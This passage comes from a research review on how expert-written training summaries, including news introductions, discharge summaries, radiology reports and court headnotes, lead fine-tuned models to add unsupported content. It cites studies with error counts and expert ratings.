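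Other studies also suggest that fine-tuning matters a good deal. Steed, Panda and colleagues studied two classification tasks in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and found that reducing a model's stereotypes before fine-tuning did little to make it less discriminatory afterwards. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the differences better, although pretraining still played a part. In *AdvSumm* (2025), a different training method substantially reduced BART's errors with Asian nationalities but slightly increased them for a few pairs of countries.

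A model can also misread its source. This is the most natural explanation of the intrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues found, since the journalists made so few of them. PtGen's ability to copy words gave it the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucinations but the highest rate of intrinsic ones. It could copy the right words from an article and still combine them wrongly.

The chart experiments also suggest that misreading the input and adding to it are separate problems. An earlier system, which did not receive the chart's title, had intrinsic hallucinations in 22 of 50 summaries and extrinsic ones in 13. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues switched to T5, added the title and placed each value next to its label. None of the 50 outputs they then checked had intrinsic hallucinations, but 18 had extrinsic ones. The better model and clearer input seem to have solved the misreading but not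 the additions, which fell only when the researchers cleaned the targets.

Models make things up about BBC articles even without fine-tuning on BBC introductions. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) prompted four open language models to summarize XSum articles and had GPT-4o mark any text that was inconsistent with the source. GPT-4o marked such text in 70% of summaries by Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, and 25% of those by Llama 3.1 8B, the largest. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from human annotators, but they show that unsupported targets can't explain every invention, and that models' own tendency to invent can decrease as they improve.

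### Newer language models

Little direct evidence exists on current models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the XSum mixing experiment with one. This may be partly because developers have less reason to train on such references. Huang and colleagues trained on model-written summaries instead, noting that people generally prefer summaries by large language models to the reference summaries in standard datasets.

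An early comparison of prompting and fine-tuning suggests that XSum's targets remained a problem for somewhat larger models. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), human annotators rated the faithfulness of summaries by BRIO, a fine-tuned summarizer, and a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that had seen only five examples in its prompt. Both models scored 0.94 out of 1 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. On XSum, the prompted model scored 0.70 and BRIO scored 0.58. Both did worse on XSum, perhaps because it requires such short summaries, but the fine-tuned model's score fell further.

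*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares a language model with versions of it fine-tuned for financial text. When the prompt gave no absolute figures, one fine-tuned version invented amounts of money in 96.7% of its responses, while the original model did so in less than 1%. But this comparison can't separate the effect of unsupported targets from the effect of fine-tuning on financial language in general.

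*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest test of expert summaries. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 that is small by current standards, to turn the account of a patient's hospital stay into discharge instructions. Two clinicians marked the errors in each summary without knowing which system had written it, and there was a procedure for settling disagreements.

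With a prompt alone, the model made 29 errors. After fine-tuning on instructions that clinicians had written, it made 57. The researchers also tried a different kind of training, in which the model learned to prefer summaries it had revised after an automatic checker flagged possible errors. That version made 15. Separating unsupported statements from contradictions of the source makes the pattern clearer:

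| Version of the model | Unsupported statements | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 21 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' instructions | 50 | 7 |
| Trained to prefer revised summaries | 7 | 8 |

Training raised the number of unsupported statements in some cases and lowered it in others, but it hardly changed the number of contradictions. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn from their targets to add unsupported statements, while misreading has other causes. The additions after fine-tuning were substantive, with unsupported procedures rising from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. The clinicians still rated the fine-tuned model's writing as more fluent than before, so a reader would have had little warning of these additions.

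The experiment has no version fine-tuned on clinicians' instructions with the unsupported statements removed, so it can't prove that those statements caused the increase. Further training is unlikely to be harmful in itself, because the other kind of training led to an improvement, and Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on familiar facts alone did not make a model forget others. Longer summaries could also contain more unsupported statements, but they would probably contain more contradictions too. Avoiding fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a faithful summary either, since GPT-5, a much more capable model, made 36 errors on the same task with only a prompt.

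## What do models learn from hospital summaries whose writers knew more than the record shows?

A doctor's discharge summary, like a journalist's introduction, often contains information missing from the source that a model receives, because the doctor also draws on memory and conversations with colleagues. These additions usually aren't errors. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* that a doctor may include something that nobody documented, something from a part of the record that the researchers left out, or something that changed just before the patient went home.

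### How much of a summary is in the notes?

In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) measured this gap in MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymized intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Their reference summary was the Brief Hospital Course, the section of the discharge summary that recounts what happened to the patient and why. Their source was every earlier note from the stay. On average, the source had 703 sentences across 29 notes, and the reference had 23.5 sentences.

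Software extracted the medical entities (diagnoses, medications, procedures, treatments and tests) from the reference discharge summaries and from the patients' notes. Only 60% of the entities in the reference summaries also appeared in the notes. One likely reason is that MIMIC-III has no notes from the time patients spent outside intensive care, while a discharge summary covers the whole stay. That can't be the full explanation, because the number of days patients spent outside intensive care did not correlate with the share of entities missing from the notes.

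The researchers also classed each reference sentence as supported or unsupported, using two tests. The entity test requires every medical entity in the sentence to match one in the notes. Two mentions match if they share enough standard medical codes or are worded similarly enough, so an abbreviation for stillbirth can match the word itself. The similarity test uses BERTScore to compare the sentence with a few source sentences chosen as evidence. BERTScore represents each word in context as a list of numbers, finds the closest word in the evidence, and averages the similarities. The sentence passes if the average is at least 0.75.

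Only 41% of reference sentences passed both tests. Another 28% failed both, 22% failed only the entity test, and 9% failed only the similarity test.

The tests can be too strict. One reference sentence reports the removal of a chest tube "without complications". The notes record the removal but don't mention complications, so the sentence failed the entity test. A doctor might reasonably infer from such notes that no complications occurred.

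They can also be too lenient, because they check whether the notes mention the same things, not whether the sentence relates them correctly. The researchers' example of a supported sentence says that a pacing wire was inserted in the catheterization laboratory. The evidence shown for it mentions the wire, but not where or when it was inserted. *VeriFact* (2025), a later system for checking model-written hospital summaries, partly addresses this by splitting the text into single claims. It marks each as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record, which helps to separate additions from contradictions. The figures of 60% and 41% are best read as rough estimates.

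### Rewriting the references

Fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 47,000 references had no unsupported entities, so discarding every flawed one would have left little to train on. Adams and colleagues rewrote the unsupported sentences instead, in four steps:

1. **Align.** For each reference sentence, an algorithm picks up to five source sentences as evidence, favouring words that its earlier picks have not covered. It adds more if a medical entity is still missing.
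2. **Corrupt.** Nobody had written corrected versions of the unsupported sentences for a model to learn from. The researchers therefore took the 417,000 supported sentences and had a version of BART make false variants of them, by filling in deleted words and swapping in related medical terms.
3. **Train a reviser.** Another BART model learned to recover the original sentence from a false variant and the evidence. It also learned to do so from an unrelated sentence in the same summary, since some references contain almost nothing worth keeping. Training penalized it for producing false variants and for leaving unsupported sentences unchanged.
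4. **Rewrite.** The reviser wrote ten versions of each of the 595,000 unsupported sentences, with different amounts of copying from the evidence. A scoring rule chose one to replace the original.

In one reference summary, a patient received two kinds of Robitussin for her cough. The evidence mentions the cough but neither medicine. The reviser wrote instead that she "was on BiPAP and had a cough" when she arrived on the floor (BiPAP is breathing support through a mask). The researchers present this revision as supported, but according to the evidence, the emergency ward had taken her off BiPAP before the transfer, and she spent the night on ordinary oxygen. The reviser had replaced an unsupported but probably true statement with a false one that used terms from the notes.

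The researchers then trained Longformer, a summarizer for long documents, on different versions of the references. For comparison, they tried keeping only the best-supported references and replacing each unsupported sentence with the closest sentence from the notes. All figures except the number of references are percentages.

| Training references | Number | Unsupported entities in references | Unsupported entities in model's summaries | Model's sentences that follow from the notes | Supported reference entities covered |
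|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45,000 | 39.6 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Filtered | 6,000 | 4.3 | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
| Source sentences copied in | 45,000 | 0 | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Revised, closer to the notes | 45,000 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Revised, freer wording | 45,000 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

The model trained on the original references included unsupported entities at about the same rate as the doctors, as the theory of maximum-likelihood training predicts. The model trained on the filtered references included them at about four times the rate in its targets, most likely because the 6,000 examples left after filtering were too few to learn the task well. Revising the references kept all 45,000 examples, and the models trained on them also covered more of the content that the doctors had included and the notes supported.

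The automatic measures probably make the revised references look better than they are. BERTScore helped to choose the revisions, and the same software identified unsupported entities in the references and counted them in the models' output. Revision also improved scores from a separate model that checked whether each sentence followed from the notes, but that model could have missed errors like the one about BiPAP.

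Human ratings support a more modest conclusion, that the original references clearly did harm but revising them may be no better than filtering them. A clinician read the notes for ten patients and rated three summaries for each on a scale of 1 to 5. Average consistency with the notes was 1.5 for the model trained on the original references, 3.2 for the one trained on filtered references and 3.5 for the one trained on revised references with freer wording. In one summary, the model trained on the original references invented the last four of its six sentences. The difference between filtering and revision is small enough to be chance. The model trained on revised references also had the lowest rating for coherence (2.7, against 3.5 for the original references), perhaps because the reviser rewrote each sentence without considering the sentences around it.

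In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) fine-tuned two larger open language models from 2023, Mistral and Zephyr, on about 167,000 hospital admissions. Both were still highly prone to adding unsupported entities. Clinicians who annotated the output of earlier summarizers also found incorrect claims and critical omissions that existing automatic measures had missed.

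### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with an earlier one, but many datasets pair each report with the new image alone. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports, for 18 words that usually signal a comparison, such as "unchanged" and "previous". They found at least one in 76.3% of reports. The share that actually make comparisons is probably lower, because one of the words, "change", also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes".

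Models trained on these reports write comparisons too. One described the outlines of the heart and the middle of the chest as "stable", although it had no earlier image to compare. Inventing this is risky because a doctor could take it to mean that a suspicious shadow hasn't grown.

The clearest evidence that these comparisons come from the training reports is an experiment in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023). An automatic labeller found references to earlier reports in 43.0% of the model's output. After the researchers deleted every training sentence the labeller flagged and retrained the model, the invented references fell by 99.8%. They used the same labeller to clean the data and count the references, so it would have missed any phrasing it didn't recognize, but the effect is still very large. The model's score for reporting the right findings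 fell by 4.0%, presumably because some deleted sentences also described the current image.

Ramesh and colleagues tried to keep more of the text by deleting only the words that made the comparison. They edited 103 reports by hand and used most of them to train a model that marks words for removal. Across the whole collection, this cut the number of comparison words from 259,376 to 82,074. A report generator retrained on the edited collection scored slightly higher against reports that medical annotators had removed comparisons from. On one measure of similarity in meaning, its best score rose from 0.229 to 0.235.

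Deleting words such as "are unchanged" can leave a fragment like "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours". Deletion also can't recover what the radiologist left out. If a radiologist wrote only that the heart size is stable, a faithful replacement has to describe the heart's current size, which the sentence doesn't include.

The alternative is to give the model the missing evidence. Many recent report generators receive earlier images or reports as well as the new image, according to *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026). The model then has something to base its comparisons on, though they can still be wrong. To let researchers check a generated report's comparisons against the radiologist's, Wang and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 95,169 reports as "improved", "no change"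 or "worsened". The labelling was less reliable for "worsened", where a mistake probably matters most.

### Cleaning a hundred summaries by hand

Hegselmann and colleagues trained a model to write discharge instructions, which explain the hospital stay to the patient in plain language, from the Brief Hospital Course. They removed unsupported statements from the instructions used for training. Two years later, Seethakantha and colleagues also used discharge instructions as targets, with a newer model, but did not train on a version with the unsupported statements removed.

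Two medical students in their final stage of training checked 100 doctor-written summaries against one section of each patient's record and marked every fact that the section did not support. They found 286 such facts, of which only 15 contradicted the section. The total overstates how much the doctors added, because the researchers left out the rest of the record to keep the work manageable. Even so, marking the summaries and settling disagreements took each student about 36 hours.

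The researchers then removed or replaced the marked facts and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, on either the original or the cleaned summaries. They also tested GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt and with five examples of either kind. The same students checked each version's summaries of 20 new cases without knowing which model had written them.

| Model and examples | Unsupported or contradictory facts per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
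|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning cut Llama's errors by about 40% without making it leave out more. Its contradictions didn't fall (3 before, 4 after), which fits the earlier evidence that models learn from their targets to add information but misread their sources for other reasons. The GPT-4 results are less certain because it made only 14 errors with the original examples, 8 with the cleaned ones and 9 with none. They suggest that a more capable model gained little from the doctors' examples, even after cleaning.

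Some of the additions could be dangerous. In an example with a made-up patient who took metformin for diabetes, the model trained on the original summaries generated an instruction to increase her dose to 1000 mg twice a day, which the source did not support. The model trained on cleaned summaries generated an instruction to continue her medicines as before. Hegselmann and colleagues regard most of the additions in this example as reasonable advice that patient summaries often contain, but that is hard to accept for an unsupported change to a drug dose.

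### Physicians' and models' summaries compared

If doctors' summaries contain so much that the notes don't support, a model that works only from the notes might be expected to write more faithful ones. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, compared the two for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo with the notes from each stay. Physicians then checked its summary and the original doctor's against the same notes, without knowing which was which. They found these average numbers of errors per summary:

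| Error | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Inaccuracy | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Omission | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The difference in hallucinations could easily be chance, so the model was about as faithful as the physicians in this respect, but it left out about twice as much. Reviewers still rated the two sets of summaries similarly for overall quality (3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the physicians) and judged the average error equally harmful.

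The physicians' summaries had 0.31 hallucinations each, compared with about 20 unsupported entities in each MIMIC-III reference. The hospitals and patients differed, and so did the way errors were counted. The San Francisco reviewers had the notes from the whole stay and used their own judgement about what counted as an error, while Adams and colleagues matched terms automatically against an incomplete set of notes. Much of the unsupported content in MIMIC-III therefore probably reflects missing notes and strict matching more than doctors' mistakes. Even so, a model trained on MIMIC-III learns to add details that its source notes don't support.

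Whether models omit more than physicians seems to depend partly on how long their summaries are. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. GPT-4o's averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, and reviewers rated GPT-4o's as less complete. Twenty of GPT-4o's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, most often because they left out the clinical course or the plan for further care. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a New York hospital. The tool wrote longer summaries than the physicians, averaging 282 words against 226. Junior doctors spent three minutes improving each summary, and senior physicians then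 rated the edited model versions as more complete.

The junior doctors changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians', but their editing didn't remove everything the model had invented. The senior physicians judged the edited physician version freer of false or invented statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and the edited model version freer in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129, and most of the differences they did see were slight.

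Reviewers in the Dutch study reported no hallucinations. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because they did not have the patients' records and could have noticed only implausible or inconsistent fabrications. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

The models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and none of the researchers fine-tuned them on the physicians' summaries. The results are therefore better evidence about the quality of those summaries as possible training targets than about what a model would learn from them.

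Hospital summaries are also changing as doctors adopt AI tools to help write them. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis of a journal article, reports that physicians used model-written text in their final note in 57% of 384 discharges. A developer who trains on recent discharge summaries may therefore be copying an earlier model's habits as well as the doctors'.

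Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used summaries from before language models were common to train a model that predicts which sentences in the notes a clinician's summary would cover. Their system then lists the highly ranked sentences that a new summary leaves out. In a test on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten candidates for each patient. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when a prompted language model judged importance instead.

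This use of doctors' summaries avoids unsupported additions, because the model only ranks sentences that are already in the notes, but the model can still pick up the doctors' omissions. If doctors habitually leave out something important, the model will learn to rank it low, and the system will be unlikely to flag that it's missing.

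## What do models learn from headnotes and other court summaries?

Court summaries are easier to check than hospital summaries, which may depend on what a doctor remembered. Courts publish their opinions, so anyone can compare a headnote with the opinion it summarizes. Where they differ, only the opinion is law. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), the US Supreme Court called a headnote "simply the work of the Reporter, giving his understanding of the decision". The reporter is the official who prepares the court's opinions for publication. Training on headnotes rewards a model for producing the headnote, even where it differs from the opinion.

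### The *Santa Clara* headnote

The best-known mismatch between a headnote and its opinion comes from a tax dispute. California let individuals deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property but denied railroads the same deduction. The Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay. It argued, among other things, that a corporation is a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War to protect freed slaves, and that California was therefore denying it the equal protection of the laws.

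In 1886, the Supreme Court ruled for the railroad in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* because the state's tax board had counted the fences beside the tracks, which only county officials could assess. That error made the whole assessment invalid. Justice Harlan's opinion says the Court should not decide the constitutional questions unless it had to, and it did not decide them.

The syllabus (the headnotes printed above the opinion) in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific R. Co.* opens by stating that the defendant corporations are persons under the equal protection clause. The reporter, J.C. Bancroft Davis, also wrote that Chief Justice Waite told the lawyers before the hearing that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the clause applied to these corporations, because all the justices thought it did.

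Davis wrote to Waite after the decision to check his note of the remark. Waite replied that it was accurate enough and left Davis to decide whether to mention it, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision". Waite's biographer, C. Peter Magrath, later found the letters.

Davis's headnote correctly reported the justices' view, although that view appears nowhere in the opinion. But a syllabus lists what a case decided, so putting the view in the first line falsely presented it as a ruling. A model trained on the opinion and this headnote would learn to announce a ruling on a question that the opinion expressly leaves open.

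Later judges read *Santa Clara* as its headnote presents it. In a 1938 dissent, Justice Black argued that the Fourteenth Amendment was never meant for corporations, but even he wrote that the Court had "decided for the first time" in *Santa Clara* that they could be persons. The comment *Constitutional Law-Corporations-Artificial "Persons" and the Fourteenth Amendment* (1950) reports that students of constitutional law considered the point well settled. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts limit on corporate spending in referendums and cited *Santa Clara* in a footnote for the proposition that corporations are persons under the amendment.

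It's less clear that the headnote changed the law. The Court ruled directly on the question two years later, in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*, and reached the same answer. The idea was also common before 1886. *The Uneasy Relationship* (Harkins, 2014) shows that state courts had almost universally read "person" in statutes to include corporations, and that Justice Field had already applied the amendment to corporations as a circuit judge in 1882.

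Corporations made heavy use of the Fourteenth Amendment. Winkler (2018), in *We the Corporations*, cites a count of the cases the Court decided under it between 1868 and 1912, of which 312 concerned the rights of corporations and 28 the rights of African Americans. But Winkler finds that the Court has more often treated a corporation as an association asserting its members' rights than as a separate legal person. The headnote probably gave later judges a convenient citation for a rule they would have adopted anyway.

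The mistake's spread from a summary into later sources matters more for training. A headnote that repeats Black's sentence about *Santa Clara* would match Black's opinion but misstate what the Court decided in 1886. Comparing each headnote with the opinion it summarizes would not catch this error.

### Who writes the summaries, and what they leave out

*Santa Clara* can't show how often headnotes are wrong, and the main collections of court summaries don't include an error rate. They do describe how people wrote the summaries, which gives some idea of what a model would learn from them.

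*Legal Case Document Summarization* (Shukla, Bhattacharya et al., 2022) pairs 7,130 Indian Supreme Court judgments with their headnotes, and 793 UK Supreme Court judgments with the court's own press summaries. *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (Rolshoven, Rasiah et al., 2024) collects about 20,000 leading decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, each with a headnote in German, French and Italian. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo et al., 2022) uses 9,280 summaries of about 4,500 US civil rights lawsuits from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website that documents such cases.

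| Collection | Writers | Readers | What the writers leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian headnotes | Legal experts | Lawyers looking for precedents | Some parts of the judgment, since nothing requires a headnote to cover them all |
| UK press summaries | The court | Press and public | Most of the detail: a typical judgment has about 13,000 words and its summary 1,100 |
| Swiss headnotes | Clerks and judges | Lawyers doing research | Nearly everything except the main legal points and provisions |
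| US case summaries | Law students and lawyers | Lawyers, scholars and the public | Technical language and most of the documents filed in the case |

These choices suit the intended readers, but another expert might choose differently. Rival publishers write their own headnotes for the same opinion, so no single set is the correct one. Shukla and colleagues showed the Indian headnotes to two recent law graduates and a professor, who were "not much satisfied" and wanted a summary to represent every part of a judgment: the facts, arguments, statutes, precedents, reasoning and ruling.

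The two graduates then wrote summaries of that kind for 50 judgments, working through each part separately. Fifty were too few for training, so the researchers trained their models on the headnotes and used the graduates' summaries only for testing.

The Swiss collection has a different limitation because it contains only leading decisions. Their headnotes state the legal principle that made each decision worth publishing as a precedent. Rolshoven and colleagues hope that models can help with the many decisions that have no headnote, but most of those are presumably routine. A model trained only on leading decisions may attribute a new principle to a case that only applies an old one, overstating the ruling even if every headnote in its training data was accurate. Each decision also supplies three targets, one per language, so an omission in the original headnote probably appears in all three.

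### A closer look at carefully written summaries

The Clearinghouse takes more care than most publishers. Its writers receive training, follow written guidelines and work from a checklist of facts, and a more experienced person reviews every summary. Shen and colleagues argue that this process reduces the risk of unsupported facts. They also note that 94% of the words in the long summaries appear in passages shared with the source documents, compared with 67% for the BBC introductions in XSum.

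Even so, the guidelines allow unsupported content to get in in several ways. They tell writers to begin with a quick web search, which may turn up news articles or blog posts about the case. Writers also use some documents to understand the case that are never added to the collection, so a model doesn't see them. Reviewers can check a summary against the docket (the court's list of everything filed in a case), but more often they just read it and look for gaps or implausible events. This should catch a confusing date, but probably not a wrong date that seems plausible.

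A claim can change between the long and short summaries of the same case. Shen and colleagues illustrate the collection with a lawsuit against Ford over a test for apprentices that disadvantaged Black applicants. The long summary states that the case "presumably closed in 2008", an inference from the lack of further docket entries. The short summary drops the uncertainty and states that the case is closed.

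The one-sentence summary changes the settlement as well. In the long version, Ford agreed to pay $8.55 million and to implement a new selection process. In the one-sentence version, Ford paid $8.55 million "to redesign its selection process", which reads as if the money was for the redesign. Nearly every word of that sentence is in the longer summaries, so a count of shared words would not detect the problem. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the writers' training and review don't always prevent it. Researchers also train models to produce the short versions from the long ones, and training on this example would reward the model for dropping "presumably".

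### American courts in Indian cases

*Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2024) reports the clearest case of a model carrying over content from its training summaries, though those summaries may have been entirely correct. The model, LegLED, summarizes long legal documents. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 2,700 pairs of documents and summaries about US civil lawsuits, drawn from releases about securities litigation. Deroy and colleagues tested it on judgments from India and the UK.

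LegLED repeatedly inserted American courts and laws into its summaries of Indian and UK cases. It attributed one Indian land case to a "U.S. District Court for the District of Ludhiana", which does not exist. In its summary of a UK case, a British judge agreed to an order against future violations of the US Securities Act of 1933. It summarized another UK case, in which two women from Morocco had sued foreign embassies, as a New York judgment in favour of Saudi Arabia.

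Deroy and colleagues think these phrases probably came from the US training pairs, and what happened next supports them. They fine-tuned LegLED further, on 7,030 Indian pairs for one version and 693 UK pairs for another. They did not see any American courts or statutes in the new versions' summaries. The proportion of names and numbers that also appeared in the judgment rose in both countries:

| Model and test cases | Names found in the judgment | Numbers found in the judgment |
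|---|---|---|
| LegLED, Indian cases | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| After training on Indian headnotes | 82.7% | 97.6% |
| LegLED, UK cases | 87.4% | 91.4% |
| After training on UK press summaries | 88.2% | 98.9% |

This problem differs from the one in the news experiments. The sentence "The U.S. District Court entered a final judgment" may have been true in every training example that contained it. The model learned that legal summaries usually begin this way and kept writing such sentences after the documents changed. Cleaning the original summaries might not have helped, because they may have contained no errors.

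Even after training on Indian headnotes, about 17% of the names in the model's summaries did not match the judgment. Headnote writers may have added some of these names from their own knowledge, and others may be mistakes by the model or by the software that finds names. A comparable figure for the headnotes themselves would help separate these explanations, but Deroy and colleagues do not give one.

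They also used SummaC, an automatic checker that scores how well each sentence of a summary follows from the source, from 0 to 1. Training on the Indian headnotes raised LegLED's score from 0.66 to 0.86. This gain may not mean much, because Shukla and colleagues had earlier run a version of the same checker on the experts' summaries, which averaged only 0.49 for the Indian headnotes and 0.37 for the UK press summaries. They decided that the checker was unreliable for legal text and left its scores out of their results. It may simply give higher scores to summaries that copy from the judgment. The figures for names and numbers are cruder but easier to trust.

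Some errors clearly don't come from headnotes. Deroy and colleagues also prompted general-purpose models from OpenAI, without fine-tuning them on court summaries. In its summary of an Indian criminal case, GPT-3.5 changed a sum of 29,500 rupees to 26,500 and included a conviction under a section of the penal code that the judgment does not mention. Another model wrote that a UK agency was trying to recover £4.5 million. The judgment mentions $2.5 million and, separately, a clause 4.5, and the model apparently confused the two. These are misreadings of the source, like the ones in news and medicine that cleaner training targets did little to fix. The models are several generations old, so such errors are probably rarer now.

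### Did the models inherit the headnotes' omissions?

If headnotes tend to leave out part of a judgment, a model trained on them should leave it out too. Shukla and colleagues provide some evidence. Three law experts read seven systems' summaries of five Indian judgments and rated from 0 to 5 how well each summary represented each part of the judgment. Some of the systems were trained on headnotes, while others selected sentences by fixed rules, without training on headnotes. The table gives average ratings for five of the systems.

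| System | Learned from headnotes? | Final ruling | Facts | Arguments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSDR | No | 4.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| CaseSummarizer | No | 2.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| SummaRuNNer | Yes | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Gist | Yes | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| BART | Yes | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

BART nearly always failed to convey who had won. The headnotes may not be the cause, even though they exist to state points of law and may not dwell on the result. CaseSummarizer also did badly on the ruling without having seen a headnote, and Gist did fairly well after training on them. The experts noticed that several systems' summaries started well and got worse from the middle onwards. A ruling usually comes at the end of a judgment, so a system with this weakness would miss it whatever it was trained on.

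Every system did poorly on the arguments, including the two that had learned nothing from headnotes, so the headnotes can't fully explain that result either. The experiment used only five judgments, which is too few to conclude much more.

The way the researchers prepared the training data could also have created errors. BART can process only about 770 words at a time, so they cut each judgment into pieces and assigned every headnote sentence to the piece containing the most similar sentence. The method assigns a headnote sentence to a piece even if nothing in the judgment supports it. And if a headnote sentence correctly combines a fact from the beginning of the judgment with a rule from the end, its piece contains only one of them, so the input supports only part of the target.

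### What lawyers thought of the drafts

Short inputs probably caused trouble in the US collection too. The documents for a case average more than 75,000 words, so a model that reads 770 words sees about 1% of them. The Clearinghouse's checklist requires the filing date, the court's full name and the judge's name. If these are missing from the part the model reads, it has to guess them. When Shen and colleagues first showed BART's summaries to the Clearinghouse's experts, the experts' main complaint was that BART invented this kind of information. They said correcting a summary would take longer than writing one from scratch.

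The researchers then made the model's task much easier. Two Clearinghouse writers chose the relevant documents, marked useful passages and grouped them by event, and the model wrote one paragraph at a time from those passages. The writers used this system for 40 new cases and edited the drafts until they were fit to publish.

The editors rated the drafts 0.43 out of 3 on average, where 0 meant completely unusable and 1 meant somewhat helpful but needing changes to more than half of the text. They made an average of 87 word-level edits per paragraph, equal to about three quarters of a paragraph's length, and made the text 65% longer. In interviews, they still complained of wrong or missing key facts. The work took 180 hours including rating, or 4.5 hours per case, while a typical summary takes an expert one to four hours. The experiment had no comparison group, but there's no sign that the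 drafts saved time.

The result is evidence that careful training summaries can't make up for a model that doesn't receive, or can't use, most of its source text. It doesn't measure what AI can do with legal documents now, because BART was a small model even in 2022 and current models can process far more text at once.

Rolshoven and colleagues tested newer models on the Swiss headnotes. They fine-tuned several small open models, the best of which was Qwen2.5 14B, and compared them with larger models that received one example in the prompt. The language model DeepSeek V3 compared each output with the original headnote and scored it out of 100 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and references. The fine-tuned Qwen learned the style of Swiss headnotes better than it learned to get the law right. Its wording was closer to the original headnotes on most of the standard measures, but it scored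 31, behind GPT-4o (40), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (41) and DeepSeek R1 (42).

Two lawyers also rated 189 of the outputs, covering 63 decisions, and gave somewhat higher scores than DeepSeek V3. The lawyers and the model all rated the outputs without seeing the decisions, using the original headnote as the ideal and marking down anything that differed from it.

A third lawyer avoided this problem by reading six of the decisions in full. This lawyer found that Qwen cited relevant provisions of the European Convention on Human Rights that the official headnote had left out, which the other two lawyers' method would have counted against it. Qwen also cited some wrong provisions and drew conclusions that were not in the decision. Claude's headnotes were readable but occasionally contradicted or oversimplified the ruling, and DeepSeek R1's were thorough but too long.

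Training on headnotes could cause errors like Qwen's unsupported conclusions. The clerks and judges who write headnotes know what the court meant, so they may state a conclusion more plainly than the decision does. But Claude, which was not fine-tuned, also departed from the decisions, and the lawyer did not check whether the training headnotes contain similar additions. A review of six decisions can show that these errors exist, but not what caused them. Few studies read many decisions in full, probably because it is slow and expensive.

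### Facts written after the decision

Part of a judgment is itself an expert summary, although so far the judgment has served as the reliable source for checking summaries. In the section on the facts, the judge condenses the evidence and the parties' submissions, already knowing how the case will end. The judge naturally includes the facts that matter to the decision and leaves out many that turned out not to matter.

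Taking the facts from a judgment is a serious problem for models that predict the outcome of a case, because that account could only have been written after the decision. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights are popular for such work because they set out the facts in a separate section. Predicting the outcome from that section is not the same as forecasting it before the court decides.

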